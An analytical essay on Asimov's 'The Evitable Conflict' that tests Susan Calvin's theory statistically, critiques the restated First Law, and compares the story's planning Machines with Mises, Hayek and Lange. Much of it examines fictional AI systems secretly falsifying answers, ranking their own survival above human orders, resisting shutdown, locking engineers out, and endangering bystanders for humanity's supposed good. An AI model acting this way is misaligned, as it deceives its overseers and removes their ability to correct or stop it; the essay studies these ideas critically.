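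The Machines could stop Byerley without disobeying him. Suppose, though the story doesn't go this far, that he dismisses the five directors of World Steel. Their successors know the business less well, so they rely even more on the Machine, and it gives them figures that leave several cities short of steel. Builders lay men off, and the Congress begins to wonder whether it should let Byerley do the same to the food industry. He has to stop, even though everyone has obeyed his orders.

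It is less obvious why the Machines would stop him, since he is offering to remove the same people they are trying to remove. Calvin doesn't say, but her theory suggests an answer. The Machines try to do as little harm as they can, and they pick out people in a position to threaten them. Byerley's ban would apply to every member of the Society at once. It would also turn a quiet series of business failures into a public fight about the Machines, which might make them many more enemies.

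If Byerley's ban went through without trouble, Calvin would be wrong. But if it ran into trouble, Byerley could blame Society members fighting to keep their jobs, and he would have no more reason to believe her than before.

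## How far the evidence supports Calvin

After Calvin gives her explanation for the errors, Byerley objects, "But you don't really know all this," and asks how they can take a chance on her being right. She answers that they must. She has already admitted that she is guessing, though from a lifetime's experience with robots. Five years later, she tells the reporter that this was when she "found out all the truth", although Asimov mentions nothing from those years that could have confirmed it.

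Calvin's experience may count for less here than she suggests. She began the evening by calling her one method of attack "virtually useless" on the Machines, and she never explains what has changed. She knows the First Law better than anyone, but she learned how it works mostly from robots that dealt with a few people at a time. She also accepts beliefs that nobody can check. She tells the reporter that she thinks Byerley was a robot, and that nobody can find out because he had himself atomised when he decided to die.

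Critics don't seem to have questioned Calvin's conclusion about the Machines, perhaps because Asimov's later fiction largely supports it. The study guide Shmoop, for instance, takes her conclusion for granted. But Byerley has only the evidence of 2052, and at least three other explanations could fit it: sabotage, bad luck in an increasingly complex economy, and a fault in one of the Machines.

### Sabotage, luck or a fault

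Early in the evening, Calvin points out that one faulty Machine would mislead the other three. Neither she nor Byerley returns to the possibility of a fault, and they take Silver's word that the circuits are sound.

A fault would be harder to trace the more the Machines rely on one another. In an example with numbers that are not from the story, one Machine's forecasts are 1 per cent too high, and each Machine passes a tenth of its error on to each of the others. The three sound Machines end up about 0.13 per cent too high. The faulty one gets a little of its own error back and ends up 1.04 per cent too high, eight times as far out as the rest. If each Machine passes on three tenths instead, the sound Machines end up 2.3 per cent too high and the faulty one 3.1 per cent, which makes the source much harder to pick out. Byerley has just visited all four Regions and could compare them, but the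 only overall figures he discusses with anyone are Ching's.

The link between the failures and the Society for Humanity is evidence against both a fault in the Machines and luck, since either should affect members and non-members alike. It doesn't help Byerley choose between sabotage and Calvin's theory. Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more likely to turn up when that theory is true, and members' names should appear among the failures whether they are sabotaging the economy or the Machines are getting rid of them. Someone who thought sabotage three times as likely as Calvin's theory before hearing about the members should still think so afterwards.

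Villafranca's protest is more useful evidence. If he really followed the Machine and its answer later changed, he didn't sabotage the canal. But Calvin could be wrong even if Villafranca was telling the truth. The Machine takes in new data all the time, and it had presumably learned about the cave-in by the time his superiors put his figures through it again. An honest Machine might then have allowed for heavy rain when it hadn't before. Or it might have corrected a brief fault, as Silver says the Machines do. Villafranca also had an obvious reason to lie.

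Ching is a better witness. He is defending the Machine when he mentions that it failed to warn Vrasayana about the rival iodine plant, so he has no reason to invent the failure. He doesn't explain how he knows, and he may have only Vrasayana's word for it. But if he is right, Vrasayana had no warning to ignore, which counts against Byerley's theory. Still, luck or a fault could easily explain the missing warning.

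Calvin's theory explains why Society members keep turning up, why the answer changed and why there was no warning. Sabotage doesn't easily explain the last two, and luck or a fault doesn't explain the first. This is a better argument for her theory than the one she gives Byerley, but it depends on the link to the Society being more than a coincidence.

Calvin puts more weight on the members' own losses, which are weaker evidence. An engineer whose canal caves in is likely to lose his post whatever caused the cave-in, and a factory with outdated equipment may fail without anyone intending it. Byerley started from a list of things that had gone wrong, so he was bound to find people who had done badly. A member who lost his position while his plant was doing well would be much stronger evidence, but Byerley has no such case.

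The losses also fit a milder version of Byerley's theory, in which the members have no plot, but some suffer losses because they are too proud to take the Machine's advice. This version avoids the awkward idea that Vrasayana gave up his factory for the cause. It still can't explain the missing warning, and if Calvin is right that the Machine corrects for disobedience, the Machine should have allowed for their pride.

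### How surprising is the link to the Society?

Byerley says that the Society has few members, but many of them run things, so they may hold a fair share of the world's senior posts. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a member holds one senior post in five. The chance that four managers, each running something alone, would all be members is 1/5 multiplied by itself four times, or 1 in 625. Boards of directors are different. The chance that a board of ten has no members at all is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11 per cent, so about 89 per cent of such boards would have at least one. The results for smaller shares are as follows:

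| Members' share of senior posts | Chance that four single managers are all members | Chance that a board of ten has at least one member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 625 | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 65% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 6.25 million | 18% |

Of Byerley's four cases, only Villafranca and Vrasayana were in charge on their own. With a share of one in five, both would be members by luck once in 25 times. At Consolidated Cinnabar, Byerley knows of "one, at least, of the men concerned", and at World Steel five of the directors were members, but Asimov doesn't give the size of either group. If there were ten men at Cinnabar, finding at least one member would be unsurprising. At World Steel, luck would produce five or more members about 3 per cent of the time on a board of ten and about 37 per cent of the time on a board of twenty. Assuming ten men at Cinnabar, the chance of all four cases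 together is about 1 in 850 with the smaller steel board and 1 in 76 with the larger one.

One in five is probably too high for the places where the two men worked, because the Society is mainly Northern. Ngoma complains that Mexico is too close to the North, but Vrasayana's plant is far from it, in the East. If members are rare there, his membership is harder to put down to luck.

These calculations also assume that Byerley chose his cases without thinking about the Society, but he may have chosen them with it in mind. He tells Calvin that his first four examples "happen to come to mind" and that there are more, and he is already thinking about the Society when he asks her to look through his records. If there were forty failures, each with one person in charge, about eight of those people would be members by chance, enough to fill Byerley's list twice without any real link between membership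 and the failures. Vrasayana's case is less open to this objection, because Ching brought it up for another reason and Byerley found out about the membership afterwards, but it is only one case.

Byerley never mentions the number he needs most, which is how many failures occurred with no member in charge. Suppose members run 200 of a thousand firms, and ten of those 200 have run into trouble. If forty of the other 800 firms have also run into trouble, the rate is 5 per cent in both groups and membership makes no difference. If only four have, members' firms are failing ten times as often. Byerley would have the same ten names to show Calvin in both cases.

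Even a real difference in the rates might have another explanation. A manager who had done badly under the Machines would have a good reason to join a society that wanted to get rid of them. Villafranca used to attend the annual conference, so he probably joined before the cave-in, but nobody says when the others did.

### Cases that don't fit

Nobody has linked the layoffs at Tientsin to a member of the Society, so if the Machine intended them, its target is unclear. There may be a member whom Byerley hasn't found. The layoffs may not be an error, since a vat has to close when people tire of its yeast, and the new plant at Colombo needs workers. Or the Machine may have misjudged a fashion, which would contradict Calvin's assurance to Byerley that nothing is wrong. If the Machine can make one mistake in the East, it may have made another when it failed to warn Vrasayana.

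The canal poses a different problem for Calvin's theory. If she is right, the Machine let part of a construction site collapse to get one engineer, Villafranca, demoted, and it must have been very sure where the workers would be standing. If it was trying to do as little harm as possible, it could surely have found a gentler way to move him, such as recommending him for a better-paid job on a minor project.

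Calvin claims that World Steel's directors will lose control of the industry, but as far as anyone knows they still have their jobs. Her claim could have been a useful prediction if she had given a date. Without one, it can't be proved wrong while they stay in office, and she could count a director's retirement in ten years as a success.

### Testing a theory that predicts concealment

Byerley can't settle the matter by asking a Machine whether Calvin is right, because if it said no, she would reply that it was sparing his feelings. Palomar College's *Canceling Hypotheses (Conspiracy Theory)* describes a fallacy in which two claims, neither acceptable alone, support each other and together shut down investigation. Calvin comes close to this. She believes the Machines are hiding something because they have a plan, and she treats their silence as evidence of the plan. Her reasoning isn't completely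 circular, because the missing warning is evidence of a different kind.

It would be unfair to reject Calvin's theory just because it is hard to refute. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, argues that this complaint is reasonable only when there is no reason to think that powerful agents are steering the inquiry away from the truth. A chemist can assume that her samples aren't trying to mislead her, but the people who investigated Richard Nixon couldn't assume that about him, and they might have given up too early if they had insisted on a theory that was easy to refute. Calvin offers a reason for the Machines to mislead people, and they have the power to do it.

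Keely also objects that, as time passes and no good evidence appears, believers in a conspiracy theory have to distrust more and more people and institutions, until they have little reason to believe anything. He doubts, too, that large groups can keep explosive secrets, since somebody will feel guilty and tell a lover or a relative. This doubt favours Calvin over Byerley. The conspiracy she suspects has four members, none of whom has a family, while his involves ambitious executives in several parts of the world.

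The evidence supports Calvin less well on whether the Machines can be trusted. If they give false answers when they think it is good for people, Byerley can no longer rely on the second answer about the canal, or on any other answer they have a reason to falsify. Calvin hardly seems to notice this. She is sure that the Machines are hurting only a few people, and only slightly, but officials who leave nearly everything to the Machines might not notice if many more people were being hurt.

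Byerley could look for better evidence before he bans anyone. The errors are so small that a few months of checking would do the world very little harm, although he thinks there is no time to lose. He could start with the canal, because a single answer is much easier to check than the brain that produced it. An engineer who could never have planned the canal could still check whether the instructions for the cut allowed for heavy rain. If Villafranca kept a copy of the first answer, it would show whether he had told the truth. If that answer didn't allow for heavy rain, Byerley could then find out what rainfall data the Machine had at the time. If the Machine had the right data and left it out, it was either faulty or doing so on purpose.

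To check the Society as a whole, Byerley's staff could list every failure of the past year before looking up who was a member, then compare members with everyone else. To look for a fault spreading between Machines, they could have each Machine work through old problems without the results of the other three. A fault in one Machine should then show up only in its own Region.

An experiment could separate Byerley's theory from Calvin's more directly. After the Machine had issued its answers for the month, Byerley could choose some Society members by lot and make them exchange plants with managers he trusts. If the members have been sabotaging their plants, those plants should recover under the new managers. If the Machine's answers are to blame, the trouble should continue however faithfully the new managers follow them. The result would be clearer for members who had always followed the Machine's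 instructions. If a member had a history of disobedience, the Machine might have allowed for it in its answer, and a new manager who followed that answer exactly would run into trouble even if the Machine meant no harm.

Byerley might get only one good chance at this test, because the results would go back to the Machine as data and it would then know about the exchanges. If it had something to hide, it could give perfect answers until he lost interest. A saboteur who knew that Byerley was watching could behave just as well.

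## How a law against harming people becomes a duty to manage society

Even if all of Byerley's tests came out in Calvin's favour, he would know only that the Machines were pushing certain people out of their posts. He still wouldn't know why robots built never to hurt anyone would do such a thing. Calvin's answer is an argument about the First Law, and she gets through it in a few sentences. Set out in order, it runs:

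1. The Machines are robots, so they obey the First Law.
2. They work for all humanity and not for any single person.
3. For them, the First Law therefore becomes: "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm."
4. Economic dislocation harms humanity more than anything else does.
5. The likeliest cause of economic dislocation in future is the destruction of the Machines.
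6. The Machines must therefore preserve themselves first, and remove whatever threatens them.

Byerley never questions the new wording of the law, and most of the argument depends on it.

### Whom the law protects

Calvin treats it as obvious that a robot working for everybody must protect humanity instead of each person. But a town's only doctor works for everybody in the town, and she still may not take a healthy man's kidneys to give to two neighbours who need them. The Machines might likewise owe the First Law to each of 3.3 billion people separately. In that case, the Eastern Machine could not have let Vrasayana lose his iodine works to benefit other people, however many there were.

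"Escape!", an earlier story in *I, Robot*, provides a better reason for restating the law, although Calvin doesn't give it. A rival of U.S. Robots asks its thinking machine to design an engine for interstellar travel, and the machine breaks down. Alfred Lanning, the former research director at U.S. Robots, explains what probably happened. His own company's machine, the Brain, could never supply a solution that involved killing or injuring people. It would treat a problem that required one as insoluble, and if someone pressed it urgently enough for an answer, it might be unable either to answer or to refuse.

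A Machine under that rule could not plan a canal. Suppose, for illustration, that one worker in 10,000 dies each year on large construction projects. If a canal takes 20,000 people five years to build, about ten of them will die, and a Machine with good records would know this before digging began. Refusing to plan the canal could also break the rule, because people who needed the water or the trade might suffer without it. Much of economic planning involves the same conflict. A new iodine plant ruins the owner of the old one, but without it everybody keeps paying for a wasteful process.

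Calvin says in "Escape!" that a dilemma instantly ruins a calculating machine that has no personality. By 2052 she says the Machines have no personality either. Yet the Eastern Machine has been choosing between different people's interests for about ten years, and it still works. It must have a way of weighing one harm against another, and a law that protects humanity as a whole would provide one.

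"Humanity" can mean two things here. It can mean individual people, in which case a Machine would try to harm as few of them as possible, as little as possible. Or it can mean something that outlasts any particular people, such as the species or its civilisation. Both meanings would usually lead to the same advice, but they would not if a Machine had to choose between an epidemic that killed a million people and left every institution standing, and a slow decline that killed nobody but ended with empty universities and no one who could read the books. Calvin seems to be counting people when she says that a Machine may harm one person only "to save a greater number". When she speaks of "the ultimate good of Humanity", she could mean either.

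### What the words about inaction add

Roger Clarke writes that Asimov and his editor Campbell formulated the Laws in 1940 to cope with the danger that robots might harm people. A ban on harming people would have covered most of that danger. Under such a ban, the Machines would have to avoid giving harmful answers, but they could leave the Society for Humanity alone. If its members ignored the answers and ruined the economy, they would be responsible for the harm, not the Machines. But the First Law also forbids allowing harm through inaction, so the Machines have to act in advance to prevent harm that people might cause.

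Asimov had already shown how far this can go in "Little Lost Robot", which takes place in 2029 at a research base among the asteroids. The physicists there sometimes had to work briefly in weak gamma radiation, which did them no harm. But robots kept dashing in to drag them out, and the stronger fields destroyed the robots' brains. When the physicists explained that a man could safely stay for half an hour, the robots replied that he might forget and stay for an hour. The government eventually had U.S. Robots build a few robots whose First Law forbade them to harm people but didn't require them to protect people from harm.

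The ordinary robots' caution had some basis, since a physicist might forget to look at his watch. But they gave a small chance of harm to one man more weight than his work, his orders and their own survival. A robot with the same caution and the whole world to look after would find something to prevent almost everywhere. For example, the head of a steel company who merely dislikes the Machine's advice might one day ignore it, others might copy him, and people might lose confidence in the Machines. This harm depends on several uncertain steps, but the ordinary robots also acted to prevent a speculative harm.

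In the same story, Calvin points out that leaving out the words about inaction would also be unsafe. A robot without them could let go of a heavy weight above a man without breaking its law, because it would know that it was fast enough to snatch the weight away. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide to do nothing, and the man would be killed. Similarly, a Machine could send a city's grain elsewhere, meaning to replace it from the reserves, and then leave the reserves where they were. Preventing this requires giving the planner some duty to step in, and Calvin's argument depends on little more than that duty.

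### The worst harm and its likeliest cause

Economic dislocation is not obviously the worst thing that can happen to humanity, since earlier in the evening Byerley himself described an age when atomic weapons could have destroyed humanity. He can agree with Calvin only because he thinks economic failure leads to war, so this premise depends on his theory of history.

The destruction of the Machines is probably not the likeliest cause of dislocation, either. Bad harvests and earthquakes happen all the time, and nobody in the story has so much as threatened a Machine with a hammer. Her argument works better if she means the greatest danger, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose that a serious crop failure has one chance in ten of happening in any year and would harm ten million people. On average that is a million people a year. If the Machines have one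 chance in a thousand of being lost, and their loss would harm all 3.3 billion people, the average is 3.3 million. The rarer event is then more than three times as dangerous. (None of these numbers comes from the story.)

The result depends heavily on how bad it would be to lose the Machines. Byerley expects the law of the jungle, while Ngoma boasts that the Tropics would manage without theirs. The East might find it harder, because it has half of humanity to feed from vats and its Vice-Co-ordinator leaves the work to the Machine. Losing the Machines would also do more harm each year, as fewer managers remember how to plan for themselves. The Machines therefore have a stronger reason to protect themselves, even if they have become no better at their work.

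### How self-preservation moves to the top

Self-preservation is an ordinary robot's lowest priority. In Calvin's argument, it becomes the Machines' top priority without any change to the Third Law, because they protect themselves in order to protect humanity. Similarly, a lifeboat crew may refuse to go out in a storm that would certainly sink the boat, because others will need it tomorrow.

Robots use this reasoning in "Little Lost Robot" too, and Calvin is horrified by the result. A robot with a weakened First Law is hiding among sixty-two ordinary ones. To find it, Calvin has a weight dropped towards a man in a chair and tells the robots that electric cables between them and him will kill any robot that touches them. The ordinary robots should run to save him anyway, but all sixty-three stay in their seats. When she questions them, they explain that they would have died before reaching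 the man, and that by staying alive they might be able to save someone else later.

Calvin tells one of the robots that its thinking "has its points". But she learns that the robots had discussed the idea the night before, and concludes that the hidden robot had talked the others into it. It had no duty to save the man, so it would have given itself away by staying put while the others ran. A robot that wanted to survive had found a reason that robots with a complete First Law could accept. Calvin doesn't seem to wonder whether the Machines might have found one too.

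The Machines also go further than those robots did. The robots believed the man in the chair was beyond help, so they didn't sacrifice him by staying alive. Vrasayana and Villafranca would have been fine if the Machines had left them alone.

The Machines' duty to survive for humanity's sake should end when humanity no longer needs them. If an eleventh step in the series that led to the Machines produced a brain that could run the economy better, the Machines should help people install it and then let themselves be switched off. Calvin never discusses this. A Machine would have to judge for itself whether its successor was better, and people could hardly check its judgment.

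### What is left of obedience

Under the Second Law, a robot that cleans floors will seldom have a reason to refuse an order, because few orders about floors endanger anybody. But nearly every order about steel or food affects the welfare of many people, so once the First Law protects humanity, a Machine can find a conflict with that law in almost any order it receives.

On Calvin's theory, the Machines' errors are acts of disobedience. When a company asks how much steel to make, it is ordering the Machine to work out the right amount. A Machine that deliberately gives a different amount breaks the Second Law, unless the First Law requires the false answer. Byerley also got no explanation when he ordered the Machine to explain the steel surplus.

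An order to shut down would be the most serious case. In "Little Lost Robot" Calvin says that people could order a robot to touch electrified cables and die, since obedience ranks above self-preservation. Suppose Byerley orders the Tropic Machine to stop work for a month to test Ngoma's boast. An ordinary robot would obey such an order as long as nobody was in danger. But the Machine would expect a month of shortages and idle workers, so it would have to resist if it could. It has no arms to stop an engineer from cutting the power, but it could keep trying to delay the shutdown by telling Byerley each month that the timing was particularly bad.

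An earlier robot in the book also disobeys people for their own good. In "Reason", a robot nicknamed Cutie runs a station that beams energy to Earth. It decides that Earth doesn't exist and shuts the two engineers, Powell and Donovan, out of the control room. When an electron storm threatens to push the beam out of focus, which would burn hundreds of square miles, Cutie holds it perfectly steady. Powell decides that the robot has been following the First Law all along, whether it knows it or not. It could control the beam better than the engineers, so it had to keep them away from the controls. Powell calls this "inevitable", and Calvin uses the same word about the Machines in her last speech to Byerley.

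Powell has good reason to be content with leaving Cutie in charge, because he has seen the readings from the storm and knows what a steady beam looks like. If the Machines have taken control for humanity's good, Byerley has no similar readings to confirm that humanity is benefiting.

Calvin was much more alarmed by disobedient robots when she was younger. The robot in "Little Lost Robot" lied to her after the strictest order to tell the truth, and she called the abnormality "horribly deep-seated, and horribly frightening". She wanted to destroy all sixty-three robots to keep it from getting away. Twenty-three years later she believes that four far more powerful robots are deceiving the whole world, and she is pleased. She would presumably say that the hidden robot had only part of the First Law, while the Machines have all of it. The difference is real, but she can't detect it from their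 answers.

### How much harm the Machines may do to one person

Calvin's interpretation of the law still gives individuals some protection. She tells Byerley that a Machine can harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number of people.

A rule that allows harming one person to save a greater number protects hardly anybody when the greater number is all of humanity. Suppose that removing Villafranca from the canal lowers the chance of losing the Machines by only one in a million. With 3.3 billion people at risk, this saves 3,300 people from harm on average. The same calculation would justify killing him as easily as demoting him, so his safety depends on what Calvin means by "minimally".

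She may mean the least harm needed. If so, Villafranca is safe only because a demotion was enough, and a more stubborn man who found another important post each time he lost one might suffer worse harm. Or she may mean a fixed limit, so that a Machine will never seriously harm anyone, whatever the benefit. Her remark that Vrasayana can still earn a living suggests such a limit.

Calvin's restated law explains only why the Machines do no more harm than necessary. Vrasayana is part of humanity, so harming him more than necessary would harm humanity slightly for no benefit. But the new wording doesn't forbid seriously harming one person to prevent greater harm to others. A fixed limit would have to come from somewhere else, most obviously from the original First Law, if it still protected each person. Calvin, however, says that for the Machines this law "becomes" the new one, and she doesn't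 say that they have both.

In the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, Asimov gave his robots a new law that ranks above the other three. Inaba (2023), in *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, describes how two robots, Daneel and Giskard, arrive at this Zeroth Law through their conversations. It forbids a robot to harm humanity or to let humanity come to harm through inaction, in nearly the same words as Calvin's version. The First Law stays in place beneath it, so a robot still has a duty to each person and needs a reason from the Zeroth Law to override that duty. Calvin only restates the First Law, without adding a law or changing the ranking, and she does so only for the Machines, because of whom they work for. A robot nursemaid would still protect the child in front of it. Giskard also sees a difficulty that Calvin passes over. As Inaba explains, he says that it is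 unclear what "humanity" covers, so a robot needs further judgement before it can apply the law. Shapiro, in *The Zeroth Law of Robotics and the Robot Unconscious*, dates the Zeroth Law to "The Evitable Conflict" itself, an easy mistake because the wording is so similar.

The cave-in on the Mexican Canal is a hard case for any limit on harm to individuals. If the Machine left heavy rain out of its answer on purpose, it endangered everyone working below the cut, even if nobody died, and they had done nothing to threaten it. The robots in the asteroids would not let a man take a far smaller risk. A Machine that only had to keep the total harm down might accept the danger if it judged a death unlikely enough and Villafranca's removal important enough. But then the workers' only protection was the Machine's estimate of the odds, and Ngoma has just said that its estimate of labour for the canal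 was "a little off".

Calvin could reply that the Machine decides where the workers go, so it could have kept them away from the slope when the rain came, perhaps helped by the labour shortage that Ngoma complains of. Nothing in the story suggests that it did, and Calvin doesn't mention the cave-in when she lists what the Machines have done. If the cave-in was an accident, she loses one of her best cases. If the Machine intended it, the Machines are willing to endanger bystanders, and she should have told Byerley so.

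### Why the Machines keep quiet

Calvin's other limit is that the Machine "cannot, must not, make us unhappy". Hurt feelings count as harm under the First Law, so if people would be unhappy to learn that the Machines were directing their future, the Machines must not tell them, even if asked.

The limit can't be as strict as Calvin makes it sound. Vrasayana was surely unhappy when his factory failed, and so was Villafranca when he lost his canal. The Machines must be weighing unhappiness like any other harm, so they should also weigh the harm their silence does. Byerley is about to take away the civil liberties of everyone in the Society for Humanity because nobody has explained the errors to him. A private explanation from the Machine might have hurt his pride but prevented a purge. Calvin gives no reason to think silence does less harm, though it might if the Machine somehow expected Byerley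 to take its reply to her.

Herbie, the mind-reading robot in "Liar!", could not weigh harms this way. Two of Calvin's colleagues wanted him to solve a problem that had defeated them, but they would have lost face if a robot solved it. Calvin told him over and over that he would hurt them whether or not he answered, until he screamed and collapsed. Byerley puts a Machine in a similar position by asking for an explanation that he will hate. The Machine gives him a one-sentence reply and continues its work. If Calvin is right, it can do this because it weighs one man's frustration against everyone else's peace of mind.

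Yet Calvin is oddly careless with the secret herself. She tells Byerley, who finds it horrible, and about five years later she tells a reporter whose news service can reach three billion people. If the knowledge harms humanity, she has done what the Machines were careful to avoid. She does tell Byerley that people can only guess, "and keep on guessing", so perhaps she would say that a guess does less harm than a confession because people can choose not to believe it.

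### The good that only the Machines know

Byerley asks how an explanation could hurt anyone. Calvin replies that people don't know what humanity's ultimate good will involve, because they lack the "infinite factors" that the Machines have. It might be a pastoral life with less culture and fewer people, if technical civilisation has caused more misery than it has removed. It might also be a world of cities, a strict caste system or complete anarchy. She says the Machines are moving humanity toward whichever is best, preferably without saying so, because people think that whatever they are used to is good and would fight the change.

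The restated law, like the original, mentions only harm, and it doesn't tell the Machines to find the best possible society. Calvin's pastoral example stays close to the law, because a civilisation that makes people miserable harms them, and a Machine that left it alone would be letting the harm continue. But she offers no such reason for castes or anarchy. She seems to assume that any society short of the best one harms the people who live in it. If so, under the law's words about inaction, the Machines may never stop intervening, even when everyone is fed and at peace.

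It also undermines her own argument. She got Byerley to agree that economic dislocation harms humanity most, and she assumes that the Machines act on the same view. If people can't know what is good for humanity, it is hard to see how she and Byerley can be sure of what harms it most. The Machines might judge that a great economic upheaval was justified if it led to a quieter world.

The Machines could perhaps avoid the upheaval by going slowly. If the population fell by 1 per cent a year because people had fewer children, it would take about 120 years to go from 3.3 billion to one billion, and nobody would have to die early. (Calvin doesn't give a figure for her smaller population.) Factories could close one at a time, each for a sensible local reason. An official looking at any single year would see a few small irregularities, like the ones Byerley is investigating.

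Miller's "The Greatest Good for Humanity" (*Science Fiction Studies*, 2004) connects Asimov's future history with utilitarianism, the view that the right thing to do is whatever produces the greatest good overall. Utilitarians have long struggled to apply this view because it is hard to calculate how much good an action will do. Miller argues that Asimov's future history has the same problem, since the drive towards the greatest good for humanity is one of its central themes, and reads several of its major developments as attempts to find a better solution.

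The Machines certainly look like such an attempt. A person trying to do the most good with a steel mill would have to trace the effects of each ton through thousands of other businesses, and could not finish within the year. The Machines have the data and the speed. But calculating the greatest good also requires a rule for comparing outcomes, which more data won't supply. Suppose each person's life could be scored out of ten. In one future, a billion people live at nine. In another, 3.3 billion live at four. The second has more total happiness, 13.2 billion points against nine billion, but the first is far better for the average person. Two Machines with identical data could aim for different futures without either making an arithmetic mistake.

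Nobody in the story says which rule the Machines use or who chose it. The mathematicians may not know, because they worked out only the first brain in the series. Calvin trusts that the Machines have the right rule. The Machines would have no place in some of the futures she considers possible. A pastoral society could hardly maintain four enormous computers, and a society in complete anarchy would not follow their instructions. If such a future is best for humanity, the Machines will eventually have to bring about their own end, even though they are now removing the people who want that.

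## Whether machines could direct a world economy

When Calvin tells Byerley that "only the Machines know" what is best for humanity, she assumes that they know enough to run its economy. Ching's yeast best shows how much that involves. Yeast needs sugar, which the East makes from wood, so feeding 1.7 billion people means replanting forests all over the Region and building huge factories to break the wood down. The factories need steel and power, and some strains of yeast also need seventeen different amino acids. The Machine has to change its orders for all of these things when people tire of a flavour, preferably before they do.

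Some of this is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose (the figures are not Asimov's) that people want 100 units of power and 50 tons of steel. It takes 0.4 units of power to make a ton of steel, and 0.1 tons of steel to generate a unit of power. If a planner orders only 100 units and 50 tons, the steel mills will use up 20 units of the power and the power stations 10 tons of the steel, and people will get less than they wanted. Instead the planner has to solve two equations together:

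power = 100 + 0.4 × steel

steel = 50 + 0.1 × power

The answer is 125 units of power and 62.5 tons of steel. Economists call this input-output analysis. A whole Region would need many thousands of such equations, but a fast enough computer could solve them. The equations don't explain how the planner found out that people want 100 units of power, or that a ton of steel takes 0.4 units to make.

Choosing sites for factories requires similar information. Suppose each factory in an area costs 4 million a year to keep open, and yearly transport costs are 100 million divided by the number of factories. Five factories cost 40 million a year in all, two cost 58 million and ten cost 50 million. The Machine can easily find the best number if it has the right costs, but a new road or a better process will change them.

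### The cotton buyers

Mackenzie, who admires the Machine, gives the best argument against relying on it too much. He tells Byerley that it is a great error to think "that the Machine knows all", and describes how experienced buyers grade cotton. A buyer pulls a tuft from a random bale, looks at it, teases it out, perhaps listens to it crackle, and touches it with his tongue. He then assigns the lot to one of about a dozen classes, which determines its price and how the mills will blend it. He unconsciously weighs several dozen qualities at once and can't explain his judgement, and no textile chemist knows exactly what he is testing. So there is no data to give the Machine, and Mackenzie says there are innumerable cases like this.

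The Machine could get around this difficulty. A buyer who can't explain why a bale belongs in a certain class can still report that it does, and the Machine can use his report to plan what the mills will spin. But the Machine then depends on buyers. If all the experienced buyers retired, it could not do their job, and if one took bribes, it would have to rely on other buyers and on complaints from the mills.

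Ngoma's story about the shortage of workers in Mexico is more awkward, because nobody had thought to tell the Machine that there were too few women nearby. It could still have learned from experience that certain camps lose workers, much as Calvin thinks it learns an executive's habits. But without knowing the reason, which any of the workers could have explained, it might have kept sending more men when a regular bus to the nearest town would have been cheaper.

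Calvin has gone through the record of Mackenzie's interview before she gives her own opinion, but she doesn't answer him. She could say that the Machines don't have to know everything, as long as they know more than people do. That would be enough to support her explanation of the errors, since the Machines only needed to know about a rival plant to get rid of Vrasayana.

Mackenzie's objection is stronger against Calvin's claim about the ultimate good of humanity. Whether people would be happier in villages than in cities depends partly on feelings that they can't explain any better than the cotton buyers can explain how they judge cotton. The buyers can at least grade a bale in front of them, but nobody can report how it feels to live in a society that doesn't exist yet.

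### Mises, Hayek and Lange

When the story came out in 1950, economists had been arguing for thirty years about whether anyone could plan a whole economy from the centre. (The comparison with the Machines is not theirs. Two of the three works below are older than the story, the third doesn't mention it, and Asimov names no economist later than Marx.)

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that a state that owned all the factories, mines and land could not work out the cheapest way to make anything. People could still trade consumer goods, so a cigar might be worth five cigarettes. But nobody would buy or sell factories or raw materials, so these would have no prices. The planners could decide that they preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil. But they could not work out whether to dam a river for electricity or extend a coal mine, because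 each option uses a different mixture of resources at many stages.

Suppose (the numbers are not Mises's) that one power station takes 100 years of labour and 50 tons of steel to build, and another, just as good, takes 130 years of labour and 20 tons. The second is cheaper if a ton of steel is worth more than a year of labour. In a market, the builder can compare the price of a ton of steel with a year's wages. Without prices, the planner has no common unit for adding up labour and steel, and so can't tell which station is cheaper.

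The economy of 2052 still has companies, wages and bankruptcies, and the mines at Almaden are changing hands, so it isn't quite the kind that Mises was attacking. The Machines can presumably use the prices from such sales. But if the buyers and sellers both take the Machine's advice on what a mine is worth, the price is only the Machine's own estimate.

This is a problem for Byerley's claim that it no longer matters who owns the means of production. He is right that any owner who follows the Machine will run a factory the same way. But if Mises is right, prices are useful because they combine the judgements of many people buying and selling for themselves, so the Machines might work best if many owners ignored them. Ownership can also be a matter of pride, as it is for Szegeczowska at Almaden, and the Machine's advice can't change that.

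Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was more concerned with where planners would get their information. He agreed that if they had all of it, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic, like solving the equations for power and steel. But in his view no single mind ever has it all. One person makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, while others know about a machine that isn't fully used or a surplus stock that could fill a gap. Statistics leave out such knowledge because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

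The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought he could learn most of it from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin goes up and people who use it begin to economise. Hardly any of them need to know what happened. The few who do know act on it, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for tin and to everything made from tin.

Hayek's shipper would probably give the Machines less trouble than Mackenzie's cotton buyer, because the shipper can put what he knows into words. Every port could report to them hourly which ships have empty holds. But somebody would have to think of asking for the reports, and the shipper would need a reason to send them. In a market he makes money from what he notices, and the story doesn't explain what he would get for telling a Machine.

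Lange, a Polish economist on the other side of the dispute, had proposed in the 1930s that a socialist economy could find its prices by trial and error. Planners would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything that piled up unsold. In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), he answered an objection from Hayek and another critic, Robbins, that nobody could solve so many equations in practice. "So what's the trouble?" he wrote, since an electronic computer could solve them in less than a second. He considered the market an old-fashioned computer, and a poor one, because it works slowly, swings up and down and may never settle.

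Lange also wanted planners to calculate "shadow prices" for long-term investment, because market prices reflect only current conditions. A shadow price is roughly what one more unit of something would be worth to the plan. If an extra ton of steel would save two years of labour elsewhere, its shadow price is two years of labour. Planners could then compare steel and labour in a common unit without anybody selling steel, which Mises thought impossible.

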